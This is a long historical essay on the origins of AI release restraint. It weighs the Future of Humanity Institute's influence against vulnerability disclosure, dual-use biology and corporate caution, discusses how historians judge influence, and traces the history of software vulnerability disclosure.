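# Where AI release restraint came from: vulnerability disclosure, dual-use biology, corporate caution and the Future of Humanity Institute

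## The claim about the Future of Humanity Institute and its rivals

Release restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is a developer's choice to delay, stage, restrict or refuse the release of a model or its details. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, had long published their papers, code and trained models openly by default. Starting in 2019, some developers held models back because they thought the models could be misused.

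Explanations differ on why AI developers became more restrained about releases. One is that the restraint came from ideas and people from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford that closed in 2024. Others are that it came from security researchers' customs for disclosing software flaws, from the governance of dangerous biology, or from companies' ordinary caution about their reputations.

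### From open publication to restricted release

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community to describe the older practice of open release. A team trains a model, compares it with similar ones and writes up the result in a short conference paper. It then uploads its code, and often the model too, so that others can check the claims and build on them. After that, the team has no say in how others use the work and can ask only for a citation. Careers depend on this system, because employers look for conference papers when they hire, and some company laboratories consider them again when they promote. A researcher who withholds work therefore gives up some career benefit, which is part of why restraint needs explaining.

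When developers restrict a release, they usually withhold the model weights, the learned numbers (sometimes billions of them) that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

Application programming interface (API) access and staged release both fall between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model secret. Under API access, customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The weights stay private, and the developer can monitor use or cut a customer off. Under staged release, a developer publishes successively larger or less restricted versions of a model, with time between them to watch for harm, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. A developer can tighten API access at any time. It can also halt a staged release partway, but it cannot take back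 the versions it has already published.

### The institute

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, describes how the group began with the ethics of human enhancement and moved to AI around 2010. Bostrom had been writing a book on threats to humanity, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. From 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe led a programme on AI governance, which grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff. Relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy then worsened. The faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

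FHI studied both AI and biology because it sorted problems by how much they threatened humanity's survival, with little regard for academic discipline. Its researchers argued that natural hazards such as asteroids carry less risk of extinction than human inventions do. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI both ranked high among those inventions. In both cases, spreading knowledge can also spread the danger. Sandberg says the worry about biotechnology is how many people would gain the ability to create a pathogen.

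Two FHI concepts address that feature. Bostrom's term "information hazard" means true information that does harm when it spreads. The "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom set out in 2016 with Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas, concerns actions, such as publication, that take full effect if any one member of a group performs them. Suppose ten laboratories hold the same dangerous result, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, even though every laboratory means well. Real laboratories read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas propose that each member defer to the group's judgement or, better, that all of them build an institution to coordinate the decision.

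### The case for FHI's influence

The strongest version of the FHI account is that, before any prominent AI developer withheld a language model, FHI had worked out why well-meaning scientists might do harm by publishing and had then raised the question with the developers themselves. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the possibility of delaying or withholding some AI findings for security reasons, a year before GPT-2. FHI's announcement of that report lists OpenAI among the 14 institutions whose researchers wrote it and names Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at FHI, as lead author. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) counts dozens of former FHI staff at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, and recalls that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI.

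The boldest official version of the claim is the University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a case study submitted to Britain's 2021 national research assessment. Such submissions help decide public funding, so universities have a strong incentive to rate their impact highly. Oxford claimed that FHI's work had led to new commercial policy on safety standards for developing and deploying AI. It cited a joint paper with Google's laboratory DeepMind and a 2020 report led by OpenAI, which had promised to adopt several of the report's recommendations.

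Neither item has much to do with release. The DeepMind paper is about AI agents that people can safely interrupt. The recommendations that Oxford lists from the 2020 report concern outside auditing, incident reporting, and software that protects privacy or makes a model's workings easier to inspect. The case study covers impact up to the end of 2020 but does not mention GPT-2 or staged release. Oxford also describes the FHI contributors to the 2020 report as "led by Miles Brundage", but according to the staff table in the same document, Brundage had left the university in August 2018, about twenty months before the report came out.

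FHI's own final report gives the institute a more modest role. In it, Sandberg calls the 2018 report influential and credits Bostrom with a 2017 paper that laid out some of the key issues about openness in AI. He writes that FHI researchers helped other organisations think through their policies on information hazards, but names none of those organisations. He never credits FHI with a laboratory's decision to hold back a model. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and adds that on many of its topics FHI "was not the only early actor". In its closing statement, FHI observes only that leading AI laboratories now pursue topics that were once marginal.

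The FHI account could still be true despite this silence, since a public memoir would be unlikely to mention confidential advice to a company. But Sandberg was at the institute from 2006 until it closed and had no reason to hide such a success, so admirers who credit FHI with release restraint are claiming more for it than he did.

Ough concludes that the world would have invented AI governance without FHI, but later and with fewer skilled people. He also raises the possibility that executives such as Altman might have been less aware of superintelligence's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly. If so, FHI may have encouraged the building of the models as well as caution about them.

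### Three rival explanations

The best evidence for the FHI account is also good evidence for its rivals. When *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* raised the idea of holding back research, it cited computer security and biotechnology as fields that already did so. It also suggested a commercial model for doing it.

The first rival source is computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. This is now called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and many software engineers at AI laboratories knew the custom before they had heard of Bostrom. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which examined the debate over publishing language models, AI researchers had "heavily borrowed" both concepts and conclusions from vulnerability disclosure. The paper cautions them against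 doing so because openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in software. If anything, that caution supports the case for computer security's influence, since it suggests that researchers were already using the analogy.

The case for biology is that its dangers resemble those of AI more closely than software vulnerabilities do. Life scientists use the term "dual-use research of concern" for legitimate work whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm, and they had fought over whether to publish such work years before GPT-2, most famously in the H5N1 bird flu dispute of 2011–2012. A software maker can patch a vulnerability, but nobody can patch the human immune system by a deadline, or the credulity of people who read machine-written propaganda. A developer who thinks misuse of its model can't be patched will find more to copy in biology than in software.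 *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) draws on practice in both fields and notes that each has established procedures and institutions for restricting what researchers release, which AI lacked at that time. However, FHI, which was based at Oxford, had its own biosecurity team, so a norm from biology could have reached AI through FHI.

The corporate explanation doesn't need an imported norm. Companies have long kept valuable things secret and embarrassing things off the market. By 2018 firms were already selling image recognition and similar services to customers who never saw the technical details, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed these "central access" services as a possible template for security. The business model therefore came before the safety argument for it. A firm that sells access has to keep its weights private anyway, and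 can give safety as the reason at no extra cost. People suspected commercial motives from the start. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recorded that many machine-learning researchers took OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2 for a bid for publicity. The corporate explanation does not account well for restraint that loses a company money or standing and brings it nothing in return.

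### What each account predicts

These explanations differ in whom they credit and in the kind of restraint they predict, so choosing between them is more than a matter of taste.

| Account | Who gets a warning | Who decides | How long the delay lasts | Whether full publication follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Other laboratories able to build the same model | The developer, in deference to the judgement of its peers | Until the risk looks acceptable, with no date set | Only if the danger proves small |
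| Computer security | Whoever can fix the weakness | The finder, in negotiation with the software's maker | Until a fix or a deadline | Yes, as a rule |
| Dual-use biology | Funders, review boards and governments | A body above the individual researcher | Case by case, perhaps for good | In part, with dangerous details kept for approved readers |
| Corporate risk management | Managers and lawyers inside the firm | Executives | As long as restriction pays, or until a competitor releases something similar | Only if it suits the business; otherwise paid access |

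The entries for FHI involve the most guesswork because an information hazard is a category of harm with no set procedure for handling it, unlike security with its deadline or biology with its review board. The unilateralist's curse fills some of the gap, since it implies consulting rival laboratories before acting. FHI's habit of taking up problems early also suggests that a developer under its influence might hold back a model that is not very dangerous, to practise for one that is. On the corporate account, this would be pointless unless the publicity was worth having.

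Some forms of restraint would clearly distinguish the accounts. A delay with a fixed end and full release afterwards resembles practice in computer security, and an outside board with a veto resembles practice in biology. But the FHI account and the corporate account both allow for a company that keeps its weights private indefinitely and sells access through an API, so that arrangement can't distinguish between them. It would help to know whether the restriction ended once a competitor released a similar model, and whether the company ever held back something it had no prospect of selling.

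### Origin, carrier and motive

People arguing about FHI often confuse three questions: where an idea came from, who brought it into AI, and why a company acted on it. For example, a laboratory might delay a model's release for ninety days, following a custom from computer security. The employee who proposed the delay might have learned at FHI to worry about misuse, and the executives might have agreed because they feared a scandal. Supporters of three different accounts could each cite this case, and each would be partly right.

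FHI has a good claim to have originated the vocabulary of information hazards and the unilateralist's curse, but not the practice of holding back dangerous findings, for which the 2018 report itself cited older precedents. Its claim seems stronger as a carrier, meaning a person or body that passes on a norm it did not originate. It gathered the precedents in a report that OpenAI's researchers helped to write, and it trained people who went on to work in the industry. A carrier matters less if another would soon have come along, and Ough's verdict on AI governance suggests that one would have.

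The FHI account is that FHI's ideas or people caused developers to adopt restraint, so it most needs evidence about the developers' motives. Shared authorship and an executive's praise for a book show that developers had access to the ideas, but not that anyone acted on them. Showing that would require evidence of what people inside the companies were considering when they decided, since a reason given afterwards may have played no part. Neither Sandberg nor the University of Oxford provides such evidence for any decision to withhold a model.

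## How historians tell influence from later rationalization

Historians of ideas, like FHI's admirers, have to decide whether an earlier work made any difference when a later text resembles it or a later author acknowledges a debt to it. Historians have argued since the 1960s over how much evidence that takes.

### Skinner's conditions and their critics

The best-known standard, and one of the strictest, comes from the Cambridge historian Quentin Skinner. His *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) set three conditions for saying that one writer influenced a later one. The two must hold genuinely similar doctrines. The later writer could not have found the doctrine in anyone else's work. The resemblance must also be very unlikely to be a coincidence, which means showing that the later writer did not think of the same thing independently. When Skinner restated the conditions,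 he also asked for evidence that the later writer knew the earlier one's work.

Scholars often go wrong at the start by seeing similarities that are not there. The biblical scholar Samuel Sandmel warned in 1961 against "parallelomania", exaggerating the likeness between two passages and then declaring one the source of the other. According to Vridar's *Parallels or Parallelomania* (2014), Sandmel had found the word in a French book of 1830, whose author was attacking the theory that the apostle Paul copied much of his letter to the Romans from the Book of Wisdom. Historians of release restraint could make the same mistake. A security researcher who keeps quiet about a flaw for ninety days and a developer who holds back a language model for ninety days have both delayed publication. But the researcher is giving someone time to write a patch, while the developer may have no particular reason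 to wait ninety days. Unless the developer's delay also gives someone time to prepare a defence, the two cases are only superficially alike.

The case for FHI's influence is weak on the requirement that there be no other source. Computer security and biology also had a practice of holding findings back, and a developer could have learned it from either field or from a colleague who had worked in one. The unilateralist's curse is easier to trace to FHI, which coined the term. Coincidence is harder to rule out, because a team that sees its own model produce passable fake news could decide to keep the model private without having read any work on the subject.

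Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, had already explained why he expected so few claims of influence to succeed, using the claim that Thomas Hobbes influenced John Locke as an example. Even if a historian shows that Locke owned, read and discussed Hobbes's books, a sceptic can still attribute the similarities in their ideas to chance, and the historian cannot find out what Locke would have written without Hobbes. Adding more similarities eventually undermines the claim, because if every idea in Locke appeared in Hobbes in the same words, the historian would have shown copying rather than influence. Echoes and a shared outlook are also weak evidence, because many other writers share them, so a claim based on them amounts to saying that reading Locke reminds the historian of Hobbes.

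Skinner concluded that historians who trace one writer's influence on another are left with "the language of betting and guessing", and would do better to describe the situation in which both writers worked as fully as they can. He also thought the most systematic writers are the worst guide to what people of their time commonly believed. If he is right, Bostrom's papers are poor evidence of what machine-learning engineers in 2018 thought about publishing code.

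Francis Oakley, a historian of medieval political thought, objected that almost no claim of influence could pass Skinner's test, including claims that nobody seriously doubts. He had a stake in the matter because he worked on conciliar theory, the doctrine that a general council of the church has authority over the pope. Fasolt, in *Voluntarism and Conciliarism in the Work of Francis Oakley*, credits him with helping to show the theory's lasting influence on early modern political thought, from the Council of Constance in the 1410s to the English revolution of 1688. By 1688, the idea that a community may remove its ruler had many sources, so Skinner's test would rule out a claim of conciliar influence even on a pamphleteer who worked directly from the conciliar writers' books.

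Oakley's objection seems right about the sole-source requirement. That requirement makes sense when a historian has only two similar texts. Once there is direct evidence of borrowing, such as a note in a draft, it matters much less that the borrower could have found the idea elsewhere.

The art historian Michael Baxandall (1985) made a different complaint in a passage of *Patterns of Intention* headed "Excursus against influence", arguing that the word reverses who acts on whom. To say that one painter influenced another suggests that the earlier painter did something to the later one, but the later painter looked at the earlier pictures and did something with them. Baxandall lists dozens of verbs for what borrowers do, including copy, adapt, misunderstand, resist, parody and simplify. Few of these can be restated as something the source did to the borrower.

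This advice applies directly to release restraint. If a developer took the phrase "information hazard" from Bostrom to justify guarding a valuable product, it did something Bostrom never asked for, and the evidence would be in the developer's files, not in FHI's publications.

### Why stated reasons can mislead

Skinner denied that a person's own account of who influenced him settles the question. If the head of a laboratory says that Oxford philosophers persuaded him to hold a model back, that establishes what he claimed about himself, and perhaps believed, but not that they influenced him. He may have picked up the idea second-hand and prefer to name the more prestigious source. He may also be hiding a duller or more compromising source, since an executive has some reason to credit philosophers rather than lawyers.

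The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued more broadly in 1940 that people mostly state their motives when someone questions their conduct, and that they choose reasons the questioner will accept. Each setting has its own stock of acceptable reasons, which Mills called a vocabulary of motive. A company might tell investors that API access protects revenue and tell researchers that it protects the public, without lying to either. Mills thought the choice of one reason over another itself needed explaining. When a developer appeals to the customs of computer security, a historian can infer at least that the developer expected its audience to respect those customs.

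People can also be sincere but wrong about why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many psychological experiments and concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often do not consult any memory of how they reached a decision. Instead, they apply a general theory about what would plausibly cause such behaviour. In one of the experiments, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the one they had held all along. An executive who has spent a year defending a decision in public could similarly come to remember the defence as the original reason.

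In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous study, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for the quality of its fabric, and none mentioned its position.

Psychologists have built less on Nisbett and Wilson's work than its fame suggests. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call its legacy mixed because nobody was then running a programme of experiments that continued it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the shoppers' ignorance of what caused their deliberation does not show that they misreported the deliberation itself. Historians can apply this distinction in interviews by trusting a participant's memory of which arguments came up in a meeting more than her opinion about which one persuaded her. Nisbett and Wilson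 themselves accept that people tend to identify the true cause correctly when it is both conspicuous and plausible.

Another difficulty is that organizations sometimes adopt a practice for the sake of appearances. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, describes three ways organizations in the same field grow alike. A government or powerful partner may force a practice on them (coercive), professionals with the same training may bring the same standards to every employer (normative), or an organization that is unsure what to do may copy one that seems successful or respectable (mimetic). None of these requires evidence that the practice works, because adopting it brings legitimacy anyway.

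An AI developer with a worrying model and no procedure for handling it would be a good candidate for mimetic copying. Computer security was a respected neighbouring field with a procedure ready to use. If the developer borrowed that procedure to look responsible, the practice came from computer security, but the motive was the developer's reputation. The developer's public explanation would correctly identify the origin and omit the motive.

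### How a justification can bind

The historian Lewis Namier came close to treating public reasons as worthless in politics. According to The New York Review of Books, he regarded political ideas as "cant", a justification for positions that politicians had already taken up. Skinner opposed him. *More Theses on the Philosophy of History* attributes to Skinner the view that the intentions people profess can matter whether they are real motives or only make conduct look legitimate.

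In a 1974 essay, Skinner used the example of Lord Bolingbroke, who led the opposition to Britain's prime minister Robert Walpole and claimed to act from patriotic principle. If Bolingbroke wanted only power, he still needed people to believe in the principle, so he had to fight on the issues a patriot of the time would have chosen, such as the peacetime standing army. The principle therefore helps explain what he did, even if it never motivated him.

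A developer could find itself in the same position. Suppose it holds back a model to get attention but says it needs time to study misuse. Journalists will ask what the study found. People who believed the announcement will apply for jobs there, and may object when the next model is about to be released without a study. If their objections delay that release, worry about misuse will have played a large part in the delay, even though it played none in the first.

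A "later rationalization" is a reason that played no part in causing a decision but was given for it afterward. A reason that first appears in a press release is not necessarily a rationalization, since it may have been decisive in private for months. The label applies to a reason for one particular decision, so the same reason can be a rationalization of a company's first delay and a cause of its second.

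### Four tests for a single case

Political scientists use process tracing to test a causal claim about a single case. They look for the evidence that should exist if each rival explanation were true. The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four such tests by what passing or failing each one would prove. These tests could be applied, for example, to a hypothetical claim that an FHI report persuaded a laboratory to delay a model in June.

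Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes a claim slightly more or less likely but doesn't settle it. For example, two of the laboratory's researchers had attended a workshop at FHI. This slightly supports the claim, but other people could have attended the same workshop and still published everything. And even if nobody from the laboratory had attended, its researchers could have read the report.

A hoop test is a condition that a claim must meet to remain possible. Here, someone involved in the decision must have encountered the report's argument before June. The claim is ruled out if FHI wrote the report in August. It remains possible if the report had been circulating since February, but so do many other claims.

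Smoking-gun evidence, by contrast, nearly proves a claim when found, but its absence proves little. An email from May in which the head of research proposes the delay and gives the FHI report as her reason would be a smoking gun. If no such email turns up, she may still have proposed the delay for that reason in conversation.

A doubly decisive test either confirms a claim of influence or rules it out. Suppose that the board recorded all its deliberations, that everyone accepts the recording as complete, and that the directors discussed the decision nowhere else. The claim is true if the directors were about to approve the release until one of them read out the FHI report, and false if nobody raised the report or its arguments. Historians rarely have such evidence, and private companies rarely share it.

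### A worked example with invented numbers

The four tests are rough positions on a scale, and Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers the positions between them. Its simplest form uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence is strong when the claim makes it much more probable than the alternative does, so evidence that is highly probable under the claim can still be weak.

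The numbers in this example are invented. A developer delays releasing a model and publicly cites the customs of computer security. Either those customs motivated the delay, or the developer had other reasons and cited them only for appearance. Before looking at any evidence, a historian puts the odds between these explanations at 1 to 1.

| Evidence | Probability if motive | Probability if decoration | Odds if it turns up | Odds if a search finds none |
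|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public citation of computer security | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Private memo, written before the decision, giving the same reason | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 |

The public citation raises the historian's confidence that the developer was following computer security from 50 per cent to 60. A developer with that motive would probably cite the field publicly, but one looking for a respectable excuse might well do so too. The memo raises that confidence from 50 per cent to about 91, even though most developers who were following computer security would not have left one. People have less reason to add a respectable excuse to a document that they expect no outsider to read.

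The pattern reverses when evidence is missing. If a developer had never mentioned computer security in public, the probability would fall to 20 per cent, so the citation works rather like a hoop test. A missing memo would lower it only to about 42 per cent, as expected of a smoking-gun test.

If the citation and the memo are independent, the historian can combine them by multiplying 1.5 by 10, which gives 15 to 1. They are unlikely to be independent if the same person wrote the memo and drafted the announcement. Similarly, five executives who repeat one press briefing do not provide five separate pieces of evidence. Counting each as a factor of 1.5 would give odds of about 7.6 to 1, when together they support little more than 1.5 to 1.

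The result also depends on figures that nobody can measure. A historian who began at 4 to 1 against the claim would reach only 2.5 to 1 in favor after reading the memo. If the developer's staff expected a lawsuit and wrote their memos with a judge in mind, the 0.03 might rise to 0.1, and the memo would then move even odds only to 3 to 1. Stating the odds at least lets others see which figure they disagree with, though Skinner meant his remark about betting as a criticism.

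### When several causes were each enough

A decision can have several motives, and more than one of them may have been enough to produce it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The example left out this possibility by assuming that computer security was either the motive or a justification added later. Overdetermination also complicates the question of whether AI developers would have restrained themselves without FHI.

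In 1965 the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie described a kind of cause using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down by itself. It needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler. Together these conditions were enough to cause the fire, and without the short circuit the others would not have been. The combination was not necessary for a fire, since an arsonist could have started one. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

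FHI could have been a cause of release restraint in just this sense. Suppose a former FHI researcher at a company warns of misuse, the executives trust her, and no product depends on the launch. Together, those conditions might be enough for a delay. Suppose also that the company's lawyers want a delay because they fear a scandal, and the executives always follow their advice. Removing either the researcher or the lawyers alone would not have prevented the delay. Between them they plainly caused it, but neither counts as a cause if a cause must be something without which the event would not have happened. That definition must therefore be wrong.

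In *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), Mackie separated two situations that look alike here. In the first, a traveller in the desert has two enemies. One poisons his water can, and the other, not knowing about the poison, makes a hole in it. The traveller dies of thirst. He would have died without the hole too, but a detailed account of his death includes the hole and leaves out the poison. In the second, several bullets from a firing squad strike a person at once, and each would have killed. No detail of the death singles out one bullet, and Mackie held that only the bullets taken together can count as the cause.

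So asking whether it would have happened without FHI establishes only whether FHI was necessary in the circumstances. Even if FHI was dispensable, its argument may still have been the one that persuaded the executives, just as the hole was what killed the traveller. Only evidence about the meeting could settle that. If the executives had heard both the researcher and the lawyers and found each argument sufficient, the case would be closer to the firing squad, and it would be a mistake to look for a single decisive argument.

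The answer also depends on how precisely one describes the event. Some AI developer would probably have withheld a model eventually even without FHI, but it is much less obvious that a particular developer would have withheld a particular model in the same month and by the same method. Ough's view that AI governance would have come later without FHI concerns the timing of the whole field, and leaves open whether FHI affected any given release.

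Comparing companies gives limited evidence of FHI's influence. If developers with no connection to FHI held back similar models, such a connection was not necessary for release restraint, but it may still have contributed to restraint at the developers that had one.

### How to recognise a carrier

Skinner's demand for a sole source is hardest to meet for a carrier, which passes on norms that began elsewhere. People could have learned any norm FHI carried from biology or computer security directly from those fields. A historian who wants to credit FHI as a carrier has to show instead that FHI had adopted the norm, that someone with a say over a release learned of it from FHI before the decision, and that this person then used it.

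Small peculiarities are good evidence of how an idea reached a policy. Editors of ancient texts work out which manuscripts descend from which by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes seldom make the same odd slip independently. A correct reading could have come from any accurate copy. Similarly, a release policy that took its ideas about biology from FHI might repeat FHI's wording, examples or omissions. A policy that drew directly on biologists would be more likely to include practical details that FHI had no reason to discuss. Skinner noted that a writer's influence can come from a chance remark, or even a misunderstanding of one, and a misunderstanding is easier to trace than a sound idea.

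Employees can also carry norms into a company, by the normative route that DiMaggio and Powell describe. A former FHI researcher who joins an AI company is the obvious example, but a company that already means to be cautious will tend to hire cautious people, so her hiring may be a result of its restraint. Her presence is stronger evidence of influence if she arrived before the company began to consider holding models back and had a say in the decision.

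At a company with twenty security engineers and one former FHI researcher, the engineers could already explain delayed disclosure. The researcher might have been the only person there who could explain why one laboratory's caution achieves little if a rival publishes the same result.

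## How software vulnerabilities came to be disclosed

Security engineers who join AI companies bring a custom for handling dangerous knowledge. It grew out of more than twenty years of quarrels between people who find flaws in software and the companies that sell it. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system or damage it, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw this way. The software's maker, called the vendor, can fix the flaw with a patch, but may not bother while hardly anyone knows about it. If the finder publishes the flaw, the vendor has a reason to hurry and customers know to protect themselves, but attackers learn about it too.

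### From secrecy to full disclosure

At first, the custom was to handle software flaws discreetly. O'Reilly's *CERT’s Current Process* dates the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, to 1988, just after the first major virus outbreak on the internet. CERT/CC took private reports of flaws, passed them to vendors and later issued advisories. The advisories often told administrators where to get a patch without explaining what was wrong. In *Pro Disclosure*, Corey (1994) endorsed another administrator's complaint about this. Many programs shared the same old code, so a flaw in one vendor's version might exist in others. Someone running a version that the advisory didn't list couldn't tell whether they were at risk.

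That exchange took place on Bugtraq, a public mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993 so that anyone could post vulnerabilities and discuss how to fix them. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes it as a main centre of the "full disclosure" movement, which held that publishing flaws in detail was the best way to get them fixed. Supporters argued that attackers already knew about many of the flaws, so secrecy mostly kept administrators ignorant. Opponents thought publication helped attackers, and some called the pressure it put on vendors extortion.

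In the same 1994 discussion, the two sides disagreed about whether wide disclosure would speed up fixes, and nobody then had the data to settle the question. Simmons (1994) posted a message expressing the hope that the time between discovering a bug and fixing it widely would fall from years to months. Spafford, a computer scientist, doubted it. He told the list that some vendors were slow to develop fixes and that wide disclosure would lead few vendors to respond faster, or at all.

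Microsoft became the movement's favourite target. In 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was marketing as a more secure alternative to Unix. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw. As Goerzen and Coleman tell it, years of public shaming followed, until Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority in 2002 and Microsoft began hiring its former critics. Their account relies partly on interviews with the hackers, who have a motive to believe the shaming worked. Microsoft's customers were also suffering from destructive worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, and the worms alone might have changed the company's mind.

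### Both sides accept a deadline

In 2000 two policies moved the opposing camps closer together. A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published one of them, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000), on Bugtraq in June. Vendors had been complaining that finders never gave them a chance, or had broken an unwritten rule about advance notice, so he wrote the rule down. He said he would follow it himself and did not mean to impose it on anyone else. The policy gave a vendor five working days to respond, after which the finder could publish. A vendor could get longer if it kept talking and had a sound reason for delay. That October he released a revision, *RFPolicy v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), which he summed up as less strict about timing and stricter about communication.

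*New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. CERT/CC could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix meant changing an established technical standard. Hernan, who led its vulnerability-handling team, told ZDNet in *CERT to disclose software flaws* that some people favoured immediate disclosure and others complete silence, and that he saw a trend towards the middle.

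The old argument over full disclosure continued. At a conference that July, the security expert Marcus Ranum had said that the practice was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers who run other people's code. A year later, Microsoft also argued against full disclosure.

### "Information anarchy" and a failed standard

Scott Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handled reports of flaws in the company's products. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) blamed the security community for helping the people who wrote five recent worms, among them Code Red and Nimda. Step-by-step instructions for exploiting every vulnerability the worms used had already been published, and some worms contained the published code with the same file names. He argued that administrators do not need such instructions to protect themselves, just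 as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin.

Culp also attacked the claim that publicity makes people defend their systems. Vendors had released patches for the flaws the worms exploited before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and few customers had installed them. This is good evidence that publishing exploits did not get systems patched, but weaker evidence that keeping them private would have prevented the worms, since Culp conceded that some worm authors were skilled enough to do without published exploits.

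The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it. In Crypto-Gram (2001), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier accused Microsoft of leading an effort to restrict information about vulnerabilities. But even Culp, who argued the vendors' side, accepted that the public should eventually learn that a flaw existed. He wanted finders to wait for the patch and then publish which products were affected, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves, while keeping only the instructions for the attack private.

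Steve Christey of the research organisation MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake tried to turn this common ground into a standard. According to *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* (Fisher, 2002), their draft came out of discussions at a Microsoft conference in November 2001. In February 2002 they submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, but they withdrew it within weeks. The IETF's security leaders thought rules for human conduct fell outside its mission. Other critics objected that the draft defined "responsible" too narrowly and let vendors discourage disclosure.

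### One disclosure, step by step

The draft *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) failed as a standard, but it shows in unusual detail what researchers and vendors expected of each other. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a company's email program. Under its process, she first checks that the flaw is real, that she can reproduce it and that nobody has already reported it. On 1 March she writes privately to the vendor with everything she knows, including any code that triggers the flaw. If she can't reach the vendor, she asks a coordinator such as CERT/CC to try.

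The vendor must acknowledge her message by 8 March, and its security staff should give her a clear response by 11 March. They then try to reproduce the flaw and look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the program. They should update her every seven days unless she agrees to hear less often. If other vendors use the same code, the vendor must warn them or tell a coordinator that those vendors may be at risk.

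The vendor should aim to fix the flaw by 31 March, thirty days after the report. If it can't, it must give specific reasons, and she should allow more time if it is acting in good faith. She may also test the patch before release, because a hurried repair can leave the flaw open or break something else.

The vendor and the researcher then agree on a publication date. The vendor releases the patch and credits her. It may ask her to wait up to thirty more days before publishing details that would help attackers, so that customers have time to install the patch. If the vendor ignores her or misses the deadline without a good reason, she should work with a coordinator to announce the flaw anyway.

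This arrangement gave vendors time to fix a flaw before it became public, and it gave researchers credit, regular updates and a limit on how long they had to wait. Neither side had to trust the other much, because if a vendor stalled, the researcher would publish the flaw without a patch. The process depends on that threat, since without it a vendor could accept the private report and do nothing.

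### A new name, and firmer deadlines

In practice, vendors did stall. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010) quotes Google's complaint that vendors were invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while criminals rediscovered the same flaws. Google wanted critical vulnerabilities kept private for no more than 60 days.

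That July, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped the word "responsible". Katie Moussouris, who worked on Microsoft's relations with security researchers, wrote in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that the old name was subjective and easily misinterpreted. She quoted Wysopal, who had co-written the "responsible" draft eight years earlier and now called the word "too loaded". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already removed it from the title of its draft.

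Little else changed. Finders still reported privately and waited for a patch. The main addition was that if attackers were already exploiting a flaw, finder and vendor could warn the public together before a patch was ready. Microsoft chose attacks as the trigger because many independent observers can see whether they are happening. Microsoft set no deadline, so a vendor could still take as long as it liked to fix a flaw not known to be under attack. ISO's standard, ISO/IEC 29147, published in 2014, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, but it does not set a common deadline either.

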